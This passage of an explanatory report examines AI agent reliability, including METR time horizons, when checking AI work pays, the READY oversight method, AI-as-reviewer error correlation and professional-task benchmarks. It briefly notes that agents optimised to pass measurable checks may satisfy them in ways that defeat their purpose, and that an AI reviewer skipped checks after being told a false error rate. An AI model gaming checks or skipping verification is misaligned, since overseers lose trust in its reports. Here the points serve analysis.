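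Agents' ability to recover from errors could explain this, and so could differences between tasks. OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded on 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The kind of task affected success far more than a doubling in length did. Researchers may also have done the least promising long tasks themselves instead of giving them to agents.

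### Why the 99% horizon is so uncertain

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It says it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A small change in β also has a large effect at this level. If β in the worked example were 0.6, the 80% horizon would drop from 1.8 hours to one hour, but the 99% horizon would drop from two minutes to 17 seconds. If β were 1, the two horizons would be 2.5 hours and six minutes.

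The shape of the curve is an assumption. In a March 2026 analysis, METR tried several alternatives, including a Weibull curve, which generalises Ord's model by letting the failure rate change during a task. The Weibull curve predicted held-out results about as well as METR's own curve. But a Weibull curve with the same 50% and 80% horizons as the worked example has a 99% horizon of only 56 seconds.

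Occasional failures on very easy tasks can distort the whole curve. METR recalculated the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, as if it had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to nine. The 50% horizon fell because the curve dropped more steeply once the failures on short tasks were removed.

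Task length isn't a consistent measure of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30. In that range, a slight change in the required success rate can greatly change the estimated time horizon. The finding also counts against the simple compounding argument, which implies that AI should fail much more often on a 30-minute task than on a two-minute one.

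A firm that needs 99% reliability can't work out a safe task length from METR's chart, so it has to test the agent on its own tasks.

### The latest horizons

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, is much shorter. For Opus 4.6, METR's March analysis implies a little over an hour at 80%, against 12 hours at 50%. If the ratio were the same for Astra, its 80% horizon would be about half a working day.

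Time-horizon estimates are imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. METR's suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and a few of them could change the result considerably. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to about seven hours, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of machine learning research tasks.

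In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it was using. The November update includes longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of their human completion times are estimates. METR compared earlier estimates with measured times and concluded that about 80% were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 40 hours could plausibly take an expert anywhere from 10 to 160 hours.

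The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in those human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but it would affect old and new models alike, so the trend would barely change.

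Records of real work imply much shorter horizons than METR's chart does. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data that OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI. Faisal reports Naam's 80% horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of this gap may come from tasks that no agent could complete, whatever their length. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. In the worked example, this requirement alone would cut the 80% horizon from 1.8 hours to 19 minutes.

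### Failures that a firm can predict

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean an even chance on each task, or certain success on half and certain failure on the other half. METR found that GPT-5's results fell between these two patterns. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

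As on SRE-Bench, retries therefore help less than the average success rate suggests. GPT-5 could solve only about two thirds of these tasks in six tries, when it would have solved 98% if the attempts were independent.

But a firm whose tasks recur is better off with GPT-5's pattern. Suppose it has 90 tasks a week. After some trial runs, it can give the agent the 30 tasks the agent always completes, have staff do the 30 the agent always fails, and check the agent's work on the other 30. Staff would redo about 15 of those. If the agent instead had an even chance of completing each task, the firm would have to check all 90 outputs and redo about 45. Staff would do about 45 tasks either way, but predictable failure reduces the checks from 90 to 30. A developer can also reproduce a predictable failure, change the agent's tools or instructions, and see whether the change fixes the problem.

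This sorting has two limits. METR's "every time" refers to only about six attempts, and an agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would pass all six more than half the time, so a firm that can't tolerate rare errors needs a much longer trial. Sorting also works only for tasks that recur, because the firm can't tell which third a one-off task belongs to unless the agent gives some useful sign that it is likely to fail.

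### Is reliability improving as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whether agents can give such a sign, as part of a broader study of reliability. The researchers, who work at Princeton, drew on safety practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power to divide reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
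- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a user rewords the request, a tool fails or data arrive in a different format.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its actual performance.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, such as those on refunds or identity checks, and how much harm it does when it breaks them.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks, such as searching the web and working with files. τ-bench (tau-bench) simulates customer service, and the team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. The team also reworded each request five ways, introduced tool faults with a probability of 20%, and changed data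 formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

Over those 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. The overall reliability score, which averages the first three dimensions, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. All the models had low consistency, so an agent that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Most handled tool faults well, but many did worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning.

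Models have become better at estimating their average success rate. But an agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence doesn't help a firm decide which outputs to check. Agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures, which Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. It also declined somewhat on harder GAIA tasks, where a firm would need it most.

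The researchers reported safety separately because an average can hide rare but severe failures. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

The scoring probably exaggerates how far reliability lags behind accuracy. For each task, the score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1. So if an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, it becomes more useful, but its score falls from 1 to 0.

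This may be one reason smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Robustness to tool faults was also near its maximum for most models, so it could not improve much. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and reliability may have improved at a different rate in other kinds of work.

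More encouragingly, METR notes that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. If β stays at 0.8, the 80% horizon will remain about a sixth of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a three-hundredth. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon in about nine months, and the 99% horizon would reach it in about two and a half years.

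Both findings can be true because METR's time horizons grow whenever agents succeed more often, even if their results still vary from run to run on tasks they haven't mastered.

The two horizons may also have stopped growing in proportion. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five times its 80% horizon, but for Opus 4.6 the ratio was about ten. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed this divergence and relayed a suggestion that measurement noise had inflated recent 50% figures. METR's March analysis partly supports that view. Reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%, which would remove much of the divergence.

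### How reliable are people on long tasks?

People also fail at long tasks, so a fixed reliability standard such as 80% or 99% may be wrong. Human error lowers the reliability an AI needs to break even, and it probably becomes more common as tasks get longer. METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates how long a task takes. ErnestScribbler found that including them would raise AI horizons by 28% to 47%.

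Another measure is the longest task on which an agent still succeeds more often than people do. According to METR's fitted curves, GPT-5 succeeded more often than the people METR had hired on tasks of up to about four and a half hours, nearly twice GPT-5's 50% horizon. The agent in the worked example succeeds on 54% of eight-hour tasks. If the available people would succeed on only 50%, a firm that rejects the agent for missing an 80% standard is choosing the less reliable worker.

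For a buyer, this is the right comparison in principle, but METR's contractors are a poor substitute for a firm's own staff. They had little background knowledge of each task, and METR has acknowledged that it may not have motivated them well. The results depend heavily on motivation. Claude Opus 4.5 outperformed the contractors on tasks of almost any length, but if better-motivated people had done about twice as well on the longest tasks, it would have outperformed them only on tasks shorter than 36 minutes.

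The comparison also counts all failures equally. Some of the contractors failed because they gave up or ran out of time, which usually costs an employer less than a wrong answer submitted as finished work.

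## When does checking AI work cost more than it saves?

An agent's wrong answer does harm only if nobody catches it, but catching it takes time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, shows how long checking takes, using figures from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. An expert needs 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks and 109 minutes to review someone else's attempt. GPT-5 writes a draft in about four and a half minutes. Even if every draft were perfect, an expert who reviewed them all would finish the work only 3.6 times as fast as without AI. Graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time, and if the expert redid all the others from scratch, the speedup would shrink to 1.12 times. OpenAI's announcement that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster counted only the model's time.

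### What makes an output cheap or expensive to check

On GDPval, reviewing the work takes about a quarter as long as doing it originally took. For other kinds of work, review can take a few seconds, or it can take longer than doing the work.

| Output | Automatic test | What a person has to do | When errors show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image for an advertisement | None | Look at it | At once |
| Program with tests | Yes, for whatever the tests cover | Read the parts the tests miss | Within seconds, or after release |
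| Legal memo | Only for whether the cited cases exist | Read the cases and follow the argument | Months later, when an opponent or judge reads it |
| Strategy report | None | Redo the analysis and judge the assumptions | Years later, if ever |

How long AI work takes to check depends as much on its use as on its format. A buyer can check an advertising image at a glance because they only have to like it, but a surgeon would have to compare every label on an anatomical diagram with a reliable source. The length of the work is also a poor guide to checking time. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that checking time depends on how new the claim is, what evidence is available, how much the checker knows and what happens if the claim is wrong.

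Some parts of a legal memo are quick to check and others are slow. Legal research tools invent or misstate material in 17% to 33% of their answers, according to a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A lawyer can confirm in a minute that a case exists, but has to read it to know whether it supports the argument. Mistakes can also go unnoticed for a long time. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers in Delaware over invented authorities in a brief from the year before.

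Checking can take far less work than producing the result, even when the checker has to redo the reasoning. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes an AI-assisted solution to a mathematical problem that had been open for nearly 15 years. AI models spent twelve and a half hours on verification and still missed errors, so people had to go through the argument themselves, which was still much less work than finding the proof. Checking a strategy report doesn't save work in this way, because someone who doubts its figures has to gather them again, and a report with sound figures can still recommend the wrong thing.

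The total time spent on checking also depends on how many people check the same output. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that every reader who wants to verify a scientific paper has to reconstruct its argument. One trusted check can replace many separate ones. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written materials in a university course, recommends that a named tutor check them before release. If the check takes an hour and 300 students use the materials, that is 12 seconds of the tutor's time per student. But any error the tutor misses reaches all 300 students.

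### How much checking is worth doing

A firm can also check for a while and then stop. Lijo treats checking as a search in which each minute has the same chance of turning up an error, if there is one. Suppose that:

- a share q of drafts contain an error,
- finding an error takes κ (kappa) minutes on average,
- repairing it takes R minutes, and
- an error that nobody finds costs c minutes of work later.

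Suppose a piece of AI work contains an error with probability q, and an error takes about κ minutes of checking to find, R minutes to repair if found, and c minutes to clean up later if missed. The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about q/κ, and each error found saves c − R minutes. On average, that minute saves more time than it takes only if q is greater than κ/(c − R). If an error takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to clean up later, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the AI errs less often than that, checking its work takes more time than it saves.

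If more than 0.85% of the AI's drafts contain an error, the worker should keep checking until only 0.85% still do. That takes about 12 minutes per draft if the AI's error rate is 10% and less than one minute if it is 1%, and the finished work is equally accurate in both cases. A better model therefore saves time but doesn't improve quality until it is good enough to use unchecked. Making errors easier to find does improve quality. If finding an error took two and a half minutes instead of five, the worker would let through half as many.

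These exact results assume that the checker always has more places to look for errors. They don't hold for a short brief with nine figures, because a person who checks all nine will find every wrong one.

### The automate-versus-verify model

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the problem to the whole economy. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI that can act with broad autonomy across many tasks. They rank tasks from i = 0, the easiest to automate, to i = 1, the hardest, and give each task two costs:

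- cost to automate = i / K
- cost to verify = w × t / S

K is computing power multiplied by accumulated knowledge. The cost to verify rises with the expert's wage, w, and falls with the expert's experience, S. The feedback delay, t, is the time before events reveal whether the work was right. It is milliseconds for some programming errors and years for a venture capital investment. Catalini and colleagues treat delay as a cost because somebody remains responsible for the error as long as it stays hidden.

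A firm gives a task to AI if the cost to automate is below the wage, and can afford to verify the result if the cost to verify is below a budget, B. That produces four zones:

- The Safe Industrial Zone holds tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to verify.
- The Runaway Risk Zone holds tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.
- The Human Artisan Zone holds tasks that are hard to automate but affordable to verify.
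- The Pure Tacit Zone holds tasks that are neither.

The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues expect it to widen because computing power grows much faster than human experience. Experience may even shrink, since AI is taking over the routine work through which junior staff learn to spot mistakes.

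They predict that competition will push firms to use AI in the Runaway Risk Zone before verification catches up, and that hidden errors will pile up. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*, an article from MIT's business school, Catalini compares these errors to technical debt, the shortcuts in software that somebody has to fix later.

The prediction depends on who bears the loss from errors. A firm that bears little of the loss can break even with a much less reliable AI. Unverified work is therefore likely to spread where the harm falls on others, where it shows up late, or where managers overestimate the AI. Catalini and colleagues largely agree, and recommend stricter liability because it would raise the budget for verification.

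The verification formula probably exaggerates the cost of checking slow-feedback work. It implies that, with the same expert, an error that takes two years to surface costs about a million times as much to verify as one that surfaces in a minute. But a reader can catch a wrong market-size figure in a strategy report the same afternoon, and only the report's forecast has to wait for the outcome.

### Do firms use work they haven't checked?

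Most of the evidence comes from software, where reviews leave a public record. Developers submit a change as a pull request, which others can review before it becomes part of the project.

Several findings support the prediction. In a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, only 48% of developers said they always verify AI-written code before committing it, a figure that leaves out those who usually do. In the same survey, 38% said reviewing AI-written code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents in popular projects. Only about 13,000 had a recorded review, and in 59% of those the only reviewers were other agents. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

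Lawyers also file AI work they haven't checked. Damien Charlotin's public database listed 2,184 court cases involving AI-invented material by October 10, 2026, according to Vaquill, a legal AI company. These cases support only part of the argument, because the lawyers could have looked up the citations with little effort.

Other evidence goes against the prediction. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that people became more careful as agents spread. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects accepted had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for code written by people. People also put more work into each review. A study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code.

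Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if the developer who set the agent to work counts as a reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues found that this developer was the only person who examined the code in 40% of agent-written pull requests. The equivalent figure for human-written code was 21.5%.

Software is also a weak test of the prediction, because it is among the easiest kinds of work to verify and its errors often harm the firm that wrote it. Better evidence against the prediction would come from work that is hard to check and whose errors harm outsiders, such as consulting reports or benefit decisions. If firms held back AI from such work until they could verify its output, even as competitors went ahead, Catalini and colleagues would be wrong. Nobody has measured this well.

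### READY: the least oversight that meets a target

Firms can check some AI outputs and not others. In September 2026 the AI data company Scale AI introduced a method for deciding which ones to check, called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY). It looks for the cheapest oversight policy that meets a chosen reliability target. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the method on 750 clinical audits with 16 agent systems. In a typical audit, the agent searches an intensive-care patient's records to determine whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It then gives a verdict and its level of confidence.

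The method has four steps:

1. Run the agent on cases with known answers, and record each verdict and its stated confidence.
2. Consider every possible confidence threshold. The firm would accept verdicts at or above the threshold and send the rest to a clinician.
3. On half of the cases, pick the threshold that sends the fewest to clinicians while beating the target by five percentage points.
4. Fix that threshold and apply it to the other half. The agent qualifies only if the lower limit of a 95% confidence bound on reliability still meets the target.

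The reliability of agent and clinicians together is

(share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts) + (share reviewed × accuracy of clinicians)

Chatrath and colleagues set a target of 76% and assumed that clinicians are right 90% of the time. Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed very different amounts of review:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no oversight | 72.8% | 72.5% |
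| Cases sent to a clinician | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy on the cases it kept | 78% | 84% |
| Reliability with clinicians | 82.8% | 85.6% |

Over 1,000 audits, a hospital that chose GPT-5.4 over Sonnet 5 for its slightly higher accuracy would pay for 96 more reviews and get 28 more wrong verdicts. Sonnet 5 does better because its confidence better predicts whether it is right. Given one right and one wrong verdict at random, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for guessing. Across all 16 systems, this ability had almost no correlation with accuracy, so a benchmark score would not help a buyer find a system that has it.

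The 90% figure for clinicians is an assumption, and clinicians may do worse on the doubtful cases that agents send them. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if clinicians were right only 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4 would need them to be right 80.5% of the time.

The target is also modest, since by the same assumption clinicians who did every audit themselves would be right 90% of the time. Suppose an audit takes $50 of a clinician's time and the agents cost almost nothing to run. Sonnet 5 then saves about $35 per audit but adds 4.4 wrong verdicts per hundred audits, so it is worth using only if a wrong verdict costs less than $800. For GPT-5.4 the limit is about $420. If the target were 85%, every system would have to send more than 90% of its cases to clinicians.

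Confidence scores can be too coarse to be useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and the only suitable threshold sent every case to a clinician. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence scores were a better guide to which verdicts were right. But Qwen needed review on 62% of cases, compared with 34% for MiniMax, because its nearest available threshold overshot the target. Models can also be confident when they are wrong. About one in six of the Sonnet 5 verdicts that would have skipped clinician review was wrong.

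### Tests and samples

Where automatic tests exist, they are the best way to cut verification costs, because repeating them costs almost nothing. But they find only the faults that somebody thought to test for. If an agent writes both the program and its tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both. Catalini and colleagues warn that an agent optimised to pass a measurable check may pass it in ways that defeat its purpose.

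Sampling works for any output that a person can check. A firm that reads five outputs in every hundred learns roughly how often the AI errs, but it still lets through about 95% of the errors. Sampling is therefore most useful for deciding whether full checking can stop. In Lijo's example, where the threshold is an error rate of 0.85%, a worker needs to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below the threshold. A new version of the model would need a new trial.

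Samples can also mislead a firm that uses them to choose tasks for an agent. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, and the firm tries each task ten times and labels it reliable if at least nine attempts succeed. Lijo calculates that 38% of the tasks would earn the label by luck, with an apparent success rate of 93%. The firm can avoid this error by retesting the chosen tasks and counting only the new attempts.

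### A second AI as reviewer

An AI reviewer costs much less than a person, but it can still cost more than it saves. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tested AI fact-checkers on AI-written misinformation, checking an article cost several times as much as generating it, mostly because of web searches. Lijo compared two ways of preparing short financial briefs, neither of which let through any errors. Having a small Claude model write the drafts and a larger one review them cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the larger model do everything.

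The more serious problem is that the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the AI. Suppose an AI gets 10% of its answers wrong and a reviewer misses one error in ten. If the reviewer's misses are independent of the AI's mistakes, 1% of answers go out wrong. If the reviewer makes the same mistake as the AI on half of the errors, and so misses all of those plus one in ten of the rest, 5.5% of answers go out wrong.

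AI judges often err on the same items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between two judges' errors, which means that the ten provide only as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Switching to another type of AI judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised scoring models and general language models tended to be wrong in the same places.

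Having a different model check the work can still help somewhat. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude had written. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 56.7%, which still left more than 40% undetected. That pair did not clearly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one.

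How well AI checks work also depends on the checker's instructions and context. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models caught only a small fraction of the errors planted in research papers, but adding one sentence telling them to verify the content roughly doubled the number they caught. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that feedback from an AI judge can make work worse if the judge hasn't seen the material the work had to be consistent with, such as the source documents.

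AI review seems weakest where human review is most expensive. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared an AI judge with experts on literature reviews, which resemble strategy reports in requiring the writer to weigh many sources. The judge was fairly good at telling whether a draft covered the right papers, but poor at telling whether the evidence supported the claims. The experts ranked the human drafts first, but the AI judge rated them far below GPT-5.2's, at 310 against 2,490 on a chess-style scale.

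### Reviewers who stop looking closely

People who check AI output can become less careful after a long run of good results. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in the first seven months of 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of their reviews to 36.6% in the second. The reviewers may have become less attentive, but the agents may also have improved, and the reviewers' comments stayed as specific as before.

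Experiments give clearer evidence that effort affects how carefully AI work is checked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a trial in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. AI reviewers can skip checks for a similar reason. Lijo told one reviewer that an AI author made errors in 3% of its briefs, when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer usually checked nothing, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. When it had the true rate, it caught every error.

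The volume of AI work makes careful review harder to sustain. Stripe's coding agents produce more than 1,300 pull requests a week, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would occupy about 11 people full time. The same work describes research in which people relied less blindly on AI when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. *Verified, not generated* recommends logging how long each check takes and how many changes it produces, so that managers notice when reviewers' attention fades, before the errors reach anyone.

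## How closely do benchmark tasks resemble paid work?

To apply the break-even calculation, a firm needs the AI's success rate on its own work. Published scores come from tasks that other people chose, and those tasks differ from jobs in at least five ways:

- Test tasks come with complete instructions, but employees often have to work out what a client wants. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, shortened the prompts in OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks to 42% of their original length on average, cutting details such as where to find a figure in the files. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts.
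- Test tasks need no prior context. Employees rely on what they know about their firm's customers, software and past decisions, and Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge.
- A program often does the scoring. As the survey *Work Agents* (2026) points out, it can check only the requirements that its tests cover.
- The AI doesn't have to deal with other people. The Remote Labor Index, the freelance test, excludes tutoring and project management because they involve clients or a team.
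- Mistakes have no consequences. Of the seven sets of professional tasks that *ShellBench* (2026) reviews, only AutomationBench has a safety component. Its designers plant misleading records in simulated business software and check what the agent leaves behind.

Most of these differences make a test easier than a job. But a test is harder in one respect, because the AI usually gets a single attempt, while an employee can ask questions and revise the work after feedback.

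Benchmarks also leave out most kinds of work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks to the US government's list of occupations. Only 208 of 923 occupations have a task with at least five benchmark prompts. Coverage is best in computing and mathematics (29 of 36 occupations) and much worse among healthcare practitioners (12 of 89). Mercor produces benchmarks, so it has an interest in showing that more are needed.

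### The exposure effect

Even if every benchmark task were realistic, the score could mislead a firm that does a different mix of work. The economist Joshua Gans calls AI's uneven performance "artificial jagged intelligence". In a paper of that name (Gans, 2026), he shows that a firm's losses from AI errors are larger than one would expect from the benchmark when the tasks the firm does most are the ones the AI does worst. He calls this an exposure effect.

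Suppose the AI gets a share e of each type of task wrong. The benchmark gives each type a weight b, and the firm's own work gives it a weight w. Adding up over all types:

- benchmark error = sum of b × e
- firm's error = sum of w × e
- difference = sum of (w − b) × e

Suppose a model has an error rate of 2% on one type of task and 30% on another. A benchmark that weights them equally gives an error rate of 16%. A firm with 80% of its work in the second type would have an error rate of 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 2% = 24.4%, while a firm with the opposite mix would have one of only 7.6%. If both firms break even at 80% reliability, then judging by the benchmark's 84%, both should buy the model, but the first would lose money.

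The mix of tasks can also change which system is best. Suppose a rival system gets 12% of the first type wrong and 22% of the second. Its benchmark error rate is 17%, slightly worse than the original system's 16%. At the firm where most tasks are of the second type, the rival's error rate is 20%, clearly better than the original system's 24.4%.

Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an earlier version of the work, gives a reason to expect users to meet an AI's weak spots more often than a simple average suggests. A bridge that alternates between two-metre and eight-metre spans, with the longer spans sagging more, has an average span of five metres. But someone crossing it spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. Similarly, a large area of work that the AI knows poorly takes up more of a user's day than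 a test with one question per area would imply. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to one and four metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Better models can likewise make fewer errors and remain just as uneven.

The effect weakens if a firm can tell the types of task apart and give the AI only the type it does well. Errors in the work that firms hand over could therefore be rarer than a benchmark suggests. Gans recommends that developers report scores by task category so that each firm can reweight them to match its own mix of tasks. Gans's model also shows when a firm gains from auditing that mix before committing.

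### Would a client accept the work?

The Remote Labor Index avoids some of these problems by using whole projects that people had already done for pay. Mazeika and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and collected 550 past projects. After checking them and adding some from other sources, they kept 240, in 23 of Upwork's 64 work categories. The projects took professionals a mean of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost a mean of $633 (median $200). Each includes a client's brief, the input files and the finished work.

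Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as meeting the brief at least as well. They agreed 94.4% of the time but spent only about 11 minutes on each judgment. That is little time to find a hidden fault in a project that took a professional several days, though the team also audited every success.

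When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%. By the following spring, the best score was still only 4.2%, achieved by Claude Opus 4.6. In June 2026, Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who works on the index at Scale AI, said she didn't expect a rapid jump, according to Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026). In July, the Center for AI Safety published results of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5.

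The organisation later gave Fable 5's score as 15.8%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reported that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. A score of 16.1% corresponds to 35 successes out of 218, and 15.8% to 38 out of 240, so the evaluators seem to have completed the remaining projects. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which would probably score higher.

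Some of the rise came from more generous test conditions. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard lists an original budget of $30 per project. In July it was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. The testers had also added a second agent that reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. A client can do the same, so the higher score is still relevant, but it reflects more than improvement in the models.

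Agents' early successes were mostly in creating sound effects, separating vocals from music, designing logos and advertisements, writing reports, collecting data from websites, and making interactive charts. Agents did badly when they had to inspect complex visual or interactive work, as in architecture and game development. The best agent completed only about six projects, too few to calculate a meaningful success rate for each kind.

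The tasks Manus completed successfully were worth less than average. It succeeded on 2.5% of tasks, but these accounted for only 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991).

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the failures and found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some deliverables failed in more than one way. One agent submitted an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. By July the failures were subtler. Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring far better than earlier models had, but the evaluators still considered the stone's prongs unprofessional.

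The Center for AI Safety found that AI success rates were the same or slightly higher on projects that had taken professionals longer, so a time horizon, which assumes that longer tasks are harder, doesn't fit these results. Models couldn't transcribe music that a skilled person would write down quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

### What all-or-nothing scoring misses

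The index gives a nearly finished project no more credit than an empty file. Suppose a project takes a freelancer 11.5 hours. One agent never finishes a project, so it scores zero on the index, but the freelancer can review its draft in an hour and complete it in five more. Another agent finishes 15.8% of projects, and its other drafts are useless. If the freelancer spends an hour reviewing every draft, the first agent saves 5.5 hours per project and the second saves an average of 0.8.

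In the break-even formula, a usable draft lowers R, the cost of fixing a failed output. Sehwag told *Human Resources Director* that a 30-minute task, for example, might take ten minutes with an agent's help. Those figures are only illustrative, and controlled studies of workers give better estimates of how much time AI saves.

A benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley shows how much the scoring rule matters. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, asked more than 250 experts for projects they had already completed and turned them into 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. A program usually scores each task from 0 to 1, so the researchers can report both the share of tasks with full marks and the average score. These are the June 2026 results for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software, the best combination they tested:

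| Difficulty | Tasks with full marks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (67 tasks) | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum (55 tasks) | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam (38 tasks) | 0% | 11.2% |

Overall, this agent got full marks on 24.0% of tasks, while its average score was about 42%.

An average score of 42% doesn't mean the agent did 42% of the useful work, because someone who receives a spreadsheet with an early mistake may have to redo everything that depends on it. The Berkeley researchers partly allow for this by setting minimum conditions on many tasks. For example, a program for a cutting machine scores zero if it would make the tool collide with something, however good the rest is. Other faults only lower the score, even if a buyer would rather start again.

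### Passing the tests and passing review

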